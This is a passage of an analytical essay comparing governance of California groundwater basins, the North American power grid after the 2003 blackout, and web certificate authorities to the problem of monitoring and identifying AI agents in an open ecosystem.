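In each judgment, the court appointed a watermaster, a role originally held by the state's water agency. The watermaster checks the meters, collects each pumper's yearly total and sends the full list to all of them. Holders of water rights pay two-thirds of the watermaster's costs and the state pays the rest.

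The watermaster leaves enforcement to the pumpers, any of whom can take an offender to court. An official told Ostrom in 1960 that the office wanted to "stay as neutral as possible." When the Moneta Water Company pumped more than its share for a couple of years, the watermaster devoted several pages of an annual report to the violation, and the company soon complied. Ostrom found that the level of violations was insignificant over a combined 107 years in the three basins, although rights holders had to sue some newcomers who started pumping without buying rights.

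She explains this record with an idea from the political scientist Margaret Levi. Most people will follow a rule if they believe others are following it, and the threat of coercion against the few who break it sustains that belief. The yearly list lets each pumper check that nobody is taking advantage of its restraint.

The settlements left two problems. West Basin's producers still had rights to more than twice its safe yield. When they cut back and Central Basin did not, water began to flow underground from West Basin into Central Basin. Even with perfect rules of its own, each basin could have harmed the other, much as the companies in the glove order did.

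In 1959 voters created a replenishment district to cover both basins, with the power to tax every acre-foot pumped. It uses the money to buy water and return it to the ground, partly through a line of coastal wells that form a freshwater barrier against the sea. The district kept a staff of two and contracted the work out to the county. When its only supplier of replenishment water announced a steep price rise in 1966, the district arranged to buy reclaimed waste water, which by 1987 cost $8 an acre-foot, compared with $153 for imported water.

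Blomquist and Ostrom (1985), in *Institutional Capacity and the Resolution of a Commons Dilemma*, analysed West Basin data from about 25 years before these programmes began and 30 years after. They concluded that pumping had fallen to the safe yield and that seawater had done no further damage to water quality. Their safe yield presumably includes the water the district puts back, since the judgment allowed far more than 30,000 acre-feet.

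Ostrom describes the system as polycentric because no single body owns these basins or commands the other bodies. But the system has a designated monitor, a compulsory tax and a court that can bind people who refuse to join, so it gives little support to the idea that owners can manage without public authority. It does show that one body can monitor a whole system without commanding it, as long as another can enforce the rules.

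### The eight design principles

Ostrom drew her principles from mountain commons in Switzerland and Japan and irrigation systems in Spain and the Philippines, all of which had lasted for generations. She then argued that the California basins satisfied all of the principles.

| Principle | In the basins |
|---|---|
| 1. The resource and its users have clear boundaries | Surveys mapped the basins, and judgments listed who could pump and how much |
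| 2. Rules fit local conditions, and what users take matches what they contribute | Each basin has its own settlement, and those who pump more pay more tax |
| 3. Most people affected by the rules can help to change them | Producers meet in the water associations, and voters elect the district's board |
| 4. Monitors are users or answer to them | Pumpers can ask the court to replace the watermaster, and those in Raymond Basin have changed theirs |
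| 5. Penalties start small and rise with the offence | Publicity comes first and a court order later |
| 6. Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | The associations meet regularly, and the court keeps jurisdiction |
| 7. Outside governments accept the users' right to organise | California law lets local people create special districts |
| 8. Larger systems have several layers of organisation | Basin associations work alongside a joint district, under county and state bodies |

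The sixth match is the weakest because the West Basin case stayed open for 18 years. The list as a whole is also limited because Ostrom chose the older cases for having survived, so they cannot show how often similar arrangements fail. She called the list "quite speculative" and did not claim that every principle was necessary.

Her failed cases help fill that gap. In the Mojave Desert, northeast of Los Angeles, one very large county covers 15 basins, only some of which are connected. A single agency sued in 1966 to settle water rights for the whole region, using a lawyer who had worked on the West and Central Basin cases. The agency treated the region as one overdrawn basin, although, according to an earlier state report, two of the larger basins were not overdrawn, and it negotiated mainly with the largest pumpers. The producers had no association where they could argue these points. After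 years of conflict and several recall elections, the lawsuit stopped in 1974 with no limit on pumping.

The Mojave agency tried to act as an integrator before people agreed on what needed integrating. Ostrom attributes the agency's failure to its attempt to solve many local problems with one regional body, but the area was also far larger and more divided than the successful basins, so centralisation may not have been the only cause.

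### Large and small police forces

Ostrom also tested the case for consolidation in policing. Reformers in the 1970s wanted to merge small police forces in American cities because they assumed larger ones would perform better. *Riding in Cars with Boys*, a paper about her research methods, describes how she measured police performance from the community's perspective, using fieldwork and surveys of the people the police served.

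Elinor Ostrom summarised the results of her police studies in her Nobel lecture, published as *Beyond Markets and States* (2010). The theory behind proposals to merge police forces was wrong, because some police services cost less or worked better on a large scale and others on a small one. A metropolitan area with both large and small forces could therefore have the advantages of each.

This suggests that the functions an agent ecosystem needs may also work best at different scales. An identity registry benefits from being large, while agreement on terms such as "authorised" is easier within one trade. But residents can judge only the policing they notice. Similarly, a survey of agents' customers could easily miss a hazard that no customer had yet experienced.

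### Which conditions do agent owners share?

The basins worked under conditions that agent owners share only in part.

- **Known users.** A well stays in one place, so a court can find whoever owns it. Even so, the state agency took years to trace West Basin's producers. Agent owners share this condition on a platform that verifies them, but nobody has a list of self-hosted agents, and one owner can run many under different names.

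- **Meters.** The damage depended on a single total, so a meter on every well was enough. Monitors can count agents' messages and payments just as easily, but the danger is often in how they fit together. In the glove order, a count would have shown five ordinary shipments unless the monitor also knew that there had been only one request.

- **A fixed boundary.** Geology limited each basin, and newcomers had to buy rights from existing holders. An open agent ecosystem lacks this condition by definition.

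- **Slow change.** The sea advanced over decades, so producers could spend 16 years on a judgment. Agents act and change far faster. Their owners could still negotiate rules slowly in advance, but software would have to apply them.

Another of Ostrom's failed cases shows why a boundary that keeps newcomers out matters. Fishers in the Sri Lankan village of Mawelle took turns with large beach nets under an elaborate rota, and an observer who lived there for two years saw no dispute over whose turn it was. The beach could support 20 to 30 nets. A 1933 law capped the number at the 32 then in use, but officials let in more, some as political favours, and by 1966 there were 108. In 1971 the average net went into the water only seven times. The fishers had good rules for sharing the beach but could not keep anyone out, and owners in an open agent ecosystem would be in the same position.

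Two further conditions helped in California. Pumpers who ruined a basin lost their own cheap water, whereas the owners of two agents may both profit from a deal that harms someone else. Every pumper was also subject to the same state courts, which could bind a city like Hawthorne, but agent owners in different countries have no such court in common.

### Whose interests the settlement served

Hawthorne refused partly over money, but its officials also said that the West Basin settlement favoured industry and took water from the public. Their objection applies to polycentric systems generally, because an agreement among formally independent parties can hide differences of power.

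Blomquist and Ostrom report that the association gave its members votes in proportion to the water they pumped. The settlement also based rights on past pumping, so those who had contributed most to the overdraft received the largest shares. Households took part only through the cities and companies that supplied them.

Other evidence suggests that the largest producers did not simply get their way. Ostrom notes that the association acted only by consensus and that its voting rules kept any one group from dominating. The lawyer for the Dominguez Water Corporation, the basin's largest producer, helped draft the interim agreement, yet she estimates that the agreement reduced the company's share from 18% to 15%.

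Members of the long-lasting arrangements behind her principles did not differ greatly in wealth or skill. Ecosystems of agents are a poor match for this, because a company that develops the leading models may share one with people who run a single agent at home. Votes in proportion to traffic would give such a company most of the say over its own monitor.

The watermaster faces a milder version of this risk, because the pumpers pay most of its costs and can ask for its removal. This makes it accountable to them, but it could also tempt them to remove a monitor that was too strict. The court makes the final decision, which protects the pumpers from one another.

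## The North American power grid: voluntary rules until the 2003 blackout

North American electricity companies also set up overlapping bodies to protect the grid they shared, but for decades nobody could force a company to follow the rules those bodies wrote. The grid also fails much faster than a groundwater basin. On 14 August 2003, overgrown trees and a stalled computer program in Ohio led to a blackout across an area with about 50 million people.

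### One machine with thousands of owners

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) describes the grid as one large machine, although nearly 3,500 utility organisations ran parts of it at the time. It is actually three machines, joined by only a few small links. One covers roughly the eastern two-thirds of the United States and Canada, another covers the west, and the third covers most of Texas.

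All the generators in one of these grids turn in step, at a speed that produces alternating current at 60 cycles a second. In 2003 nobody could store electricity economically in large quantities, so generation had to match demand at every moment. If demand exceeds generation, the frequency drops, and a large drop can damage turbines.

Operators also cannot send electricity down a line of their choice without very expensive equipment. Electricity divides among all the paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, which is how strongly each path resists alternating current. Suppose two companies' lines run side by side and together carry 400 megawatts. If the first line has a third of the second's impedance, it carries 300 megawatts and the second carries 100. When a tree touches the first line and a safety device disconnects it, all 400 megawatts move to the second line at once. If that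 line can carry only 250, it soon disconnects too, and the power moves on to a third company's lines, in what engineers call a cascade.

Operators guard against cascading failures with the "N-1" rule, which requires them to run the system so that it would survive the loss of its most important line or generator. After any loss, they have 30 minutes to make the system ready for the next one.

### Reciprocity and peer pressure

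A 1965 blackout in the north-eastern United States led the industry to set up the North American Electric Reliability Council (NERC) in 1968. NERC wrote voluntary standards and checked whether companies met them. It could not punish anyone, so it relied on "reciprocity, peer pressure and the mutual self-interest". Its members were ten regional councils, which funded it and adapted its standards to local needs. The companies in those councils supplied virtually all the electricity in the United States and Canada.

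This arrangement had several features that Elinor Ostrom found in long-lasting commons. Users helped write the rules, the monitor answered to the users, and regional bodies worked within a larger one. But a power company that failed a NERC audit had no duty to fix the problem, whereas the California pumpers could take an offender to court.

Other bodies ran the grid from minute to minute. About 140 "control areas" each balanced generation and demand in their own territory, and 18 reliability coordinators monitored wider regions. FirstEnergy ran the control area in northern Ohio, and its coordinator was the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO). American Electric Power (AEP), FirstEnergy's neighbour to the south, had a different coordinator, PJM.

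### The afternoon of 14 August 2003

| Time | Event | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12:15 | MISO's main analysis program gives a bad result; an analyst corrects it but forgets to turn its automatic runs back on | MISO, at about 14:40 |
| 13:31 | A large generator near Cleveland shuts down | FirstEnergy |
| 14:14 | FirstEnergy's alarm software stalls | FirstEnergy's control room, which tells its computer staff at 15:42 |
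| 15:05 | A major line touches a tree and fails while carrying 44% of its rated load | Neither FirstEnergy nor MISO |
| 15:32 | A second line touches a tree and fails at 88% | MISO, which sees an overload elsewhere and phones FirstEnergy |
| 15:41 | A third line touches a tree and fails at 93% of its emergency rating | AEP, which owns part of the line |
| From 15:39 | Smaller lines overload and fail one after another, and parts of Akron lose power | FirstEnergy's shift supervisor, who tells his manager at about 15:45 that they seem to be losing the system |

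FirstEnergy's alarm system had no way to alert operators when it failed. When two of its servers went down, they automatically paged the company's computer staff, who restarted one, thought they had solved the problem, and did not check with the control room. The rest of FirstEnergy's system kept sending accurate data to MISO and AEP, so both had better information about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators did.

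Some of them tried to tell FirstEnergy what they saw. AEP phoned at 14:32 to ask about a line that had briefly disconnected, and again at 15:19, but FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm and took no action. The operator of a nuclear plant on Lake Erie called three times in ten minutes to report disturbances. At 15:56 PJM called to warn that another major line was overloaded. FirstEnergy still thought the trouble was elsewhere, and one of its staff remarked, "AEP must have lost some major stuff."

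The companies watched one another, as advocates of polycentric governance would hope, but they could not act on what they saw. AEP asked PJM to cut 350 megawatts of power trades to relieve one line. The Task Force later calculated that this would hardly have helped, because the line was mostly carrying power to FirstEnergy's own area. According to the investigators' model, FirstEnergy could have prevented the wider blackout, which cut off 61,800 megawatts of demand, by disconnecting customers using 1,500 megawatts around Cleveland and Akron before 16:05:57.

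### What the coordinator could not see or command

MISO was assigned responsibility for the region's reliability, which made it the closest thing to a central integrator in this case, but three weaknesses kept it from doing the job.

The first was MISO's view of the grid. After MISO restarted its analysis program, the program failed again because a line in southern Ohio had gone out of service at 14:02. PJM oversaw that line, and nobody had linked the line's status to MISO's software. The program returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

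MISO also had data that its staff could not readily use. When the first of FirstEnergy's lines failed, MISO received a signal showing a change in a circuit breaker, but operators had to look up which line the breaker belonged to. They discovered the failure that evening.

Finally, MISO lacked clear authority. FirstEnergy had not signed MISO's agreement with transmission owners, so MISO did not have the powers that NERC's policies required a coordinator to have. The Task Force thought MISO should have ordered FirstEnergy to act anyway.

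FirstEnergy believed that the line PJM called about could carry 1,310 megavolt-amperes, but MISO, PJM and AEP all used a limit of 950, or 1,076 in an emergency. This may explain why FirstEnergy could not confirm the overload that PJM reported. Like "authorised" in the glove order, "rating" meant different things to different organisations, and the investigators did not establish when or why the ratings had diverged.

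### How the safeguards spread the blackout

At 16:05:57 that line disconnected, although it had not touched anything. Its relay, a device that detects short circuits, had measured high current and low voltage and treated them as a short circuit. Over the next five minutes, another 13 important lines disconnected for the same reason. The relays worked as their owners had set them, and each protected equipment from possible damage, but together they accelerated the cascade.

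By 16:13, more than 508 generating units in parts of eight states and Ontario had shut down. Some parts of the United States had no power for four days, and estimates of the country's losses ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion.

The Task Force concluded that people cannot stop a cascade once it has begun. The 2003 cascade ended where stronger lines absorbed the surges and where some areas separated from the failing grid with enough generation to supply themselves. Most of New England kept its power, partly because automatic equipment quickly disconnected some customers to keep the rest supplied.

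### Seven broken rules and a missing one

NERC's investigators found seven violations of its own policies:

- FirstEnergy did not return its system to a safe state within 30 minutes of losing the first line.
- FirstEnergy did not warn its neighbours of the emergency.
- FirstEnergy did not use its analysis tools to assess the state of its grid.
- FirstEnergy's monitoring equipment did not adequately alert its operators.
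- MISO did not warn other coordinators.
- MISO relied on data that was not up to the minute.
- MISO and PJM had no joint procedure for trouble near their common border.

The rules also had a gap that enforcement would not have fixed. Contact with trees knocked out the three major lines, and NERC had no specific standard for keeping trees away from lines. FirstEnergy trimmed the trees along its lines every five years, which was normal in the industry. Fines for these seven violations would not have changed an industry-wide habit of letting trees grow too close.

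Other standards were vague, and NERC and the industry had known this for some time but had been slow to act. The Task Force blamed the companies that drafted and voted on the standards at least as much as it blamed NERC itself. The most important of its 46 recommendations was that Congress should make the standards mandatory and enforceable. It judged that clear, mandatory standards "might have averted the start of this blackout".

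### The Energy Policy Act of 2005

Draft bills had proposed mandatory rules since 1998. The *National Electricity Reliability Act*, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress before the blackout, would have added a section 215 on an "electric reliability organization" to the Federal Power Act. NERC and many power companies also supported mandatory rules. Congress finally added a section 215 in the Energy Policy Act of 2005.

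The Act divides the work between the industry and a federal regulator, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC):

1. FERC certifies a single reliability organisation. It chose NERC in 2006.
2. Industry experts draft a standard, and companies and other interested parties vote on it.
3. NERC submits the standard to FERC, which approves it or sends it back. FERC can order NERC to deal with a particular subject, but it does not write the standard itself.
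4. NERC and its regional bodies check compliance and can fine offenders, subject to FERC's review.

FERC's *Rules Concerning Certification of the Electric Reliability Organization* (2006) put this procedure into effect. FERC's authority over reliability covers every user, owner and operator of the main grid outside Alaska and Hawaii (FERC, 2007), so a company can no longer stay outside the system by declining to join.

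US federal regulations (eCFR) also define an "interconnection" as an area whose components operate in sync, so that one failure may make it harder for other operators to keep their own parts reliable. This definition is close to Vincent Ostrom's condition that a unit of government should match the scale of the effects it manages.

Different bodies and devices still run the grid, depending on how quickly someone has to act. NERC does not run it, and the Act did not change that.

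| Who or what | Task | Typical speed |
|---|---|---|
| FERC | Approves standards and reviews fines | Months or years |
| NERC | Develops standards, audits companies and imposes fines | Months or years |
| Reliability coordinators | Watch a wide area and direct operators in an emergency | Minutes |
| Grid operators | Adjust generators and disconnect customers | Minutes |
| Relays | Disconnect lines and generators | Fractions of a second |

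A body like NERC could give agent owners common definitions, audits and penalties, but someone else would have to halt a dangerous interaction, as happens in markets with automated traders. In 2003 the grid's coordinators were the weaker part of the system at this task, and the power to fine companies does not by itself give a coordinator better software or a wider view of the grid.

### Texas in February 2021

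The United States had no other blackout on the scale of 2003, at least through early 2021. FERC's *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint staff report with NERC, ranks that month's outages third by the amount of demand cut off, behind August 2003 and an event in the 1990s. This record is encouraging but weak evidence for mandatory standards, because very large blackouts are so rare that 17 years without one could easily be luck.

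The Texas outages also had a different cause. Cold weather had already forced power cuts there in February 2011, and federal staff recommended that generators prepare better for winter. NERC responded with voluntary guidance. Ten years later, more than 20 Texas power plants still had no winter plan, according to federal findings reported in FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*.

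The cold between 8 and 20 February 2021 affected 1,045 generating units in Texas and neighbouring states, according to *Making the Grid More Climate-Resilient* (2021), the law firm Mayer Brown's summary of the report. For more than two days, the Texas grid was missing an average of 34,000 megawatts of generation, nearly half its record winter demand. The grid's operator, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, ordered 20,000 megawatts of power cuts to prevent a collapse. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*.

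Although the arrangements for preventing the shortage failed, those for stopping a collapse worked. The operator cut off some customers before the whole system went down, which FirstEnergy had failed to do.

The federal staff also found that 81% of the outages caused by freezing happened at temperatures the owner had said the unit could withstand. Requiring owners to declare a temperature limit would therefore have provided little assurance unless somebody also tested the equipment.

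The mandatory system included Texas, because FERC's authority over reliability extends there, but its standards did not cover all the relevant hazards. Gas facilities froze as well as power plants, and no grid standard could have covered the gas facilities. The U.S. Code's *Electric reliability* defines the system that NERC's standards protect as the transmission network, its controls and the electricity from generators that the network needs. This definition does not include gas wells. Federal regulators recommended stronger requirements for both generators and gas facilities, and FERC's *Final report February 2021 freeze underscores winterization recommendations* (2021) also argued for stronger rules on preparing for cold weather.

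Texas's separation from the other grids kept the state out of the 2003 cascade, but it also limited how much power neighbours could send in 2021. Isolating groups of agents from one another would likely involve a similar trade-off.

### Does an industry ballot invite capture?

The companies that must obey NERC's standards also help write and vote on them, which creates an obvious risk of regulatory capture. Stigler expected industries to use regulation to keep competitors out. The grid's history suggests a less visible danger, that the industry will leave expensive duties vague, optional or unwritten. The missing tree standard and the voluntary winter guidance both fit this pattern.

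Neither example proves capture. A winter standard has to suit plants in both Minnesota and Texas, so it is difficult to draft even for people with no stake in the result. The industry's support for mandatory rules is also some evidence that it wasn't acting only out of self-interest, although companies can support enforcement in general and still resist a particular duty.

A power company has good reason to want its neighbours to follow strict rules, because their failures can black out its own customers. It has less reason to vote for an expensive duty when most of the harm from neglect would fall on customers rather than on other companies. If these incentives decide the vote, companies should approve stricter rules against cascades than against local shortages. The winter guidance fits that prediction, but the missing tree standard does not, since a neglected tree could start a cascade.

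FERC's approval guards against weak drafts, but it helps less when nobody has drafted a needed standard, because FERC must first notice the gap and then order NERC to fill it. Companies can also gain influence through funding. In 2003 the regional councils funded NERC, and the Task Force recommended regulator-approved funding to make NERC and the councils independent of the companies they oversaw.

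A regulator that adopted this design for agents would get technical knowledge it lacks. It would also need its own way to find hazards the industry had left out, and it would need to give votes to people who bear the losses but own no agents.

### How the grid differs from an agent ecosystem

Rules are much easier to enforce on the grid than in an open ecosystem of AI agents. About 140 control areas ran the whole grid in 2003, and regulators know who owns the power plants and transmission lines. A utility needs permission to operate and cannot move its lines abroad to escape a fine, whereas the owner of a self-hosted agent needs no licence and can run it from another country.

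Grid engineers also know in advance most of what they need to measure. Every line has a rating, and frequency shows all operators whether generation matches demand. The investigators calculated that at 15:05, just before the first major line failed, the system would have survived any one of more than 800 possible losses. Nobody can yet make a comparable list for an open agent ecosystem.

Even a complete list of that kind would miss some hazards, because the N-1 rule covers component failures, and in the glove order every component was working as its owner intended.

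## Web certificates: several authorities and a few browsers that judge them

Anyone in any country can open a website without a licence, so the web resembles an open agent ecosystem more closely than the power grid does. The web also has a working identity system. Before a browser opens an encrypted connection to a bank, it checks a certificate, a digital document that links the bank's web address to a cryptographic key. No government runs this system, and many organisations issue certificates.

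### How a browser checks a website

A website's operator generates two linked keys, a private key that stays on its server and a public key that it can give to anyone. The operator then applies to a certificate authority, which checks that the operator controls the web address, for example by asking it to place a particular file on the site. If the check succeeds, the authority puts the address, the public key and an expiry date into a certificate and signs it with the authority's own private key.

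When somebody visits the site, the browser runs four main checks:

1. The address in the certificate matches the address the user asked for.
2. The certificate has not expired.
3. The server holds the matching private key.
4. The signature leads back, usually through an intermediate certificate, to an authority in the browser's root store, its list of authorities to accept.

If one of these fails, the user sees a warning page.

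With few exceptions, every authority in the root store can sign a certificate for any address. An attacker who wants to impersonate a bank can therefore ignore the authority the bank uses and break into the weakest one on the list. Suppose each of 50 authorities has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious break-in each year. The chance of at least one break-in in a year is then 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5%, and with 100 authorities it is nearly 10%.

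Extra monitors can add protection, but extra issuers reduce it, because a false certificate needs only one careless issuer.

### Who decides what

| Centre | Role | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate authorities | Decide who gets a certificate | Browser makers can stop accepting their certificates |
| Browser makers, chiefly Google, Apple, Mozilla and Microsoft | Decide which authorities are in their root stores | Users can change browser, and businesses can add authorities on their own computers |
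| Auditors | Examine each authority every year | The authorities pay them |
| CA/Browser Forum | Sets minimum rules by a vote of authorities and browser makers | It cannot punish anyone |
| Transparency logs | Publish certificates | They cannot block a false one |

Under Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026), no single organisation, including Google, may excuse an authority from the forum's rules. But Google, like any other browser maker, can add stricter rules for its own browser, and it acts against authorities "at its sole discretion".

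Authorities must also report their own failures on Mozilla's public bug tracker. Mozilla (2024) told the forum that 136 incidents were open between January and late May of that year.

### DigiNotar, 2011

In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority, and issued more than 500 false certificates. One of them, dated 10 July, covered all of Google's addresses. DigiNotar discovered the intrusion on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed the Google certificate and told neither the public nor the browser makers.

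A Gmail user in Iran exposed the attack in late August, when he asked on a Google help forum why Chrome was showing him a warning. Google had given Chrome a short list of the authorities allowed to sign certificates for Google's sites, and DigiNotar was not on it. Few other sites had this protection. Fox-IT, the security firm that investigated, found that about 300,000 internet addresses, nearly all in Iran, had encountered the false Google certificate. Whoever used it could have read those users' email.

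DigiNotar had passed its audits. The browser makers began removing it from their lists of trusted authorities within a day or so of the user's post, and it was bankrupt by the end of September. The Dutch government, whose websites relied on DigiNotar, at first persuaded Mozilla to keep trusting the certificates those sites used. Mozilla stopped trusting them about a week later, when it became clear that the intruder might also have reached the part of the company that issued them.

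### How a public log exposes a false certificate

The false Google certificate was in existence for seven weeks before anyone outside DigiNotar noticed it. Google engineers responded by designing Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs that works as follows:

1. Before an authority issues a certificate, it sends a draft to at least two logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry, usually within a day.
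3. The authority attaches the timestamps to the certificate. Chrome rejects new certificates that lack them.
4. The owner of an address, or a service it hires, searches the logs for certificates that it never requested.

The log's operator might try to delete an embarrassing entry. To make this detectable, the log's software reduces each entry to a short fingerprint, then combines the fingerprints in pairs until one remains. Outsiders keep copies of this final fingerprint, which would change if an old entry were altered or deleted. Proving that an entry is in a log of *n* entries takes about log₂ *n* fingerprints, or about 30 for a billion entries.

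A log exposes a false certificate only after it has been issued, and only if someone checks the log. Checking doesn't require the authority's permission, whereas in the glove order no company had a right to see the others' logs.

### Symantec, from 2017

Symantec, an American security company, was one of the largest certificate authorities on the web. In September 2015, Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that Symantec's staff had created as a test. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016 onward.

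In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, an independent researcher, used the logs to find Symantec certificates that the addresses' owners had not requested. Symantec traced them to a South Korean partner that it had allowed to approve applications. Google said in March that the investigation had begun with 127 certificates and grown to at least 30,000, issued over several years. Symantec called this exaggerated and said that only the 127 were faulty.

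Google removed Symantec in stages, and Mozilla and Apple adopted similar plans. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, before the last stage.

### Entrust, from 2024

Entrust lost its place over a much smaller fault. In March 2024 it learned that certain "extended validation" certificates, for which an authority also checks the applicant's legal identity, lacked a required link to its policy document. Paul van Brouwershaven (2024), in the incident report *Entrust*, credits the discovery to Ryan Dickson, who works on Chrome's root store but wrote in a personal capacity. Two sets of industry rules had conflicted about the link, and Entrust had followed the wrong one.

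According to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024), the fault affected about 26,668 certificates. Entrust should have revoked them all within five days, but Mozilla counted only 55% revoked by 1 May. Entrust also knowingly kept issuing faulty certificates. Mozilla judged that the incidents were relatively minor at first but that Entrust's response made them much worse.

Google announced its decision on 27 June. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) cites six years of Entrust's compliance failures and broken promises to improve. Candid.Technology's *Mozilla to stop trusting Entrust's TLS certificates* (2024) reports that Mozilla's root store manager wrote that Entrust's new commitments did not differ meaningfully from those it had made in 2020 and broken. Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications", in a statement that Red Sift's *Google will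 no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024* reproduces.

He had a point, since nobody showed that an impostor had obtained one of these certificates. But the system depends on authorities revoking certificates when the rules require it, even when customers complain, and Entrust had shown that it might not revoke them.

Entrust then became a reseller for other authorities. In *Sectigo acquires Entrust business* (2025), a public discussion of the sale of Entrust's certificate business, a Sectigo representative says the company was not taking over Entrust's staff, systems or root certificates.

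| Authority | Public exposure | Decision by browser makers | Last certificates lose trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | Late August 2011 | 29 August 2011 | Early September 2011, for most users |
| Symantec | January 2017 | Google's first plan in March 2017 | October 2018, in Chrome |
| Entrust | March 2024 | Google in June 2024, Mozilla in July | When they expired, by December 2025 at the latest |

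The browser makers dropped DigiNotar within days because few sites outside the Netherlands used it. Symantec was a large authority, and removing it at once would have put warning pages on many legitimate websites, so browsers continued to trust some of its certificates for 21 months after its failures became public.

Google blocked Entrust certificates only if they were issued after 11 November 2024, and accepted older ones until they expired. DigiCert, now a competitor of Entrust, gives Apple's cut-off as 15 November and Mozilla's as 30 November. This method also depends on the logs. An authority could backdate a new certificate, but Chrome relies on the timestamps from the logs.

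### Changes in 2025 and 2026

Google used the same method against two more authorities in 2025, Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary. Its *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2025) announced that the company had lost confidence in both. Chrome stopped accepting certificates that they issued after 31 July, according to SecurityWeek's *Chrome to Distrust Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock Certificates*.

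The largest rule change came in April 2025, when the CA/Browser Forum voted to cut the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Websites will then have to renew about eight times a year, which is practical only with software. Shorter lifetimes also strengthen the browser makers. If the 47-day limit had applied when Google cut off Entrust, the last Entrust certificates that Google still accepted would have expired in December 2024 instead of lasting up to a year longer.

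Google also added its own rules in 2026. Since 15 June, authorities have had to log a draft of every certificate before they issue it. From March 2027 they must support automatic renewal, and from September 2027 each may have only two root certificates in Chrome's store. DigiCert chose 12 November 2026 as the date for moving its public certificates to newer roots, citing Google's limit.

An incident from August 2026 shows that even Google can lose track of which issuers Chrome accepts. SECOM, a Japanese authority, had issued a cross-certificate, in which one authority's root certifies another. A different company already ran intermediate authorities beneath the certified root, so the cross-certificate gave them a path into Chrome's root store without the approval that Google requires. SECOM (2026) reports that it had obtained this approval when it created such authorities directly, but had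 not realised that the cross-certificate would have the same effect. This was a small system-level hazard, because it came from the link between the two roots.

### Do the browser makers rule?

Much of this system fits Vincent Ostrom's description of polycentric governance. The authorities and browser makers are independent, they take account of one another, and they vote on common rules. Anyone can look for faults, and outsiders, not the auditors, exposed all three of the failures above.

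The power to punish is far more concentrated. Authorities must comply with rules they voted against, but browser makers can act alone when they lose a vote. In 2019 the forum voted on reducing the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to 398. Every browser maker that voted was in favour, but about two-thirds of the authorities voted against, and the proposal failed. Early the next year Apple announced that Safari would reject new certificates valid for more than 398 days. Google and Mozilla followed, and the limit became the rule in practice. When the forum voted on the 47-day limit in 2025, no authority voted against it.

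Google has the most power, because Chrome accounts for well over half of web browsing. It also runs a certificate authority, so it judges its own competitors. This creates a risk that Google will judge them in its own interest, although the removals described here don't look like examples of that. Google published its reasons, and Mozilla, which doesn't run a certificate authority, independently reviewed the evidence on Entrust and reached the same decision.

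The more serious weakness is that an authority has nowhere to appeal. On 29 February 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, discovered that its software had skipped part of a required check. It revoked 1,706,505 certificates by the 5 March deadline but left another 1,003,596 in place, many of them in active use, according to Unmitigated Risk's *Exploring Requirements for Timelines Certificate Problem Reports and Revocations*. Let's Encrypt missed its deadline for far more certificates than Entrust did but kept its place in every major root store.

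The different treatment is defensible because Let's Encrypt announced the problem promptly, revoked most of the certificates within days and reported the delay before the deadline passed. But the browser makers decide how much such conduct should count, and no independent body reviews their judgement. Vincent Ostrom's third condition, a way of settling conflicts, is therefore largely missing.

Governments can limit the browser makers' power. A European Union regulation of 2024 requires browsers to recognise a class of website certificates from authorities that member states supervise. Hundreds of security researchers objected to drafts because they feared that browser makers would be unable to remove an unsafe authority quickly. The final text lets browser makers take precautionary measures after a security breach. The regulation adds another centre of decision-making, but it could also make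 browsers accept another weak authority.

So many parties set the rules and anyone can gather evidence, but a few browser makers decide the penalties. This arrangement works partly because a browser maker loses users if its browser isn't safe, and partly because almost every visitor to a website uses one of these companies' browsers.

### Let's Encrypt and the missing issuer for agents

Until the mid-2010s, many websites did not use encryption because certificates cost money and took effort to install. Let's Encrypt opened to the public in December 2015 and offered free certificates. Software on the website's server automatically requests a certificate, proves control of the address, and installs and renews the certificate. Let's Encrypt reports that encrypted pages rose from 58% of page loads in June 2017 to 81% in February 2020. By then it was serving 192 million websites with 13 full-time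 staff.

Chrome also contributed by labeling unencrypted sites "Not secure" from 2018, which gave their owners a reason to want Let's Encrypt's free certificates.

Reid and colleagues call Let's Encrypt the closest analogue to what AI agents need. They argue that the technical standards for agent credentials are mature, but that no widely trusted issuer exists and no single party has the standing or the funding model to create one. Commercial platforms can identify their own agents but have no incentive to identify self-hosted ones. They suggest that a standards body with government funding may be best placed to start, and report that none has taken this on.

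Some companies offer to identify agents. DigiCert's *AI Agent Trust Overview* advertises an agent "passport" that lists what an agent may do and that its owner can revoke. GoDaddy's *Why the agent economy needs a digital passport* argues that ordinary web certificates fall short because they do not identify the version of an agent's code. Its alternative ties each agent to a specific version, so that others can stop trusting a compromised version. Sharif's (2026) draft standard, *draft-sharif-x509-agent-identity-profile*, would extend the format of web certificates to agents. All three schemes could issue credentials, but strangers have little reason yet to accept them.

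Money is probably not the main obstacle to creating an issuer for agents, given how few staff Let's Encrypt needed. But Let's Encrypt had two other advantages that an issuer for agents would lack.

Let's Encrypt benefited from the fact that browsers already refused certificates from unknown authorities. An established authority cross-signed its certificates so that browsers would accept them from the first day. Agents have no equivalent of the browser, a program that nearly every counterparty uses and that rejects unknown credentials by default. A free issuer of agent credentials would therefore also need something like a root store, and whoever controlled it would gain the power that Google has over certificate authorities.

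The other advantage was that Let's Encrypt only had to check control of a web address, which software can do in seconds. An agent's credential should lead to a person or company responsible for the agent, which requires checking documents or company records. Reid and colleagues note that such checks are not easy to scale.

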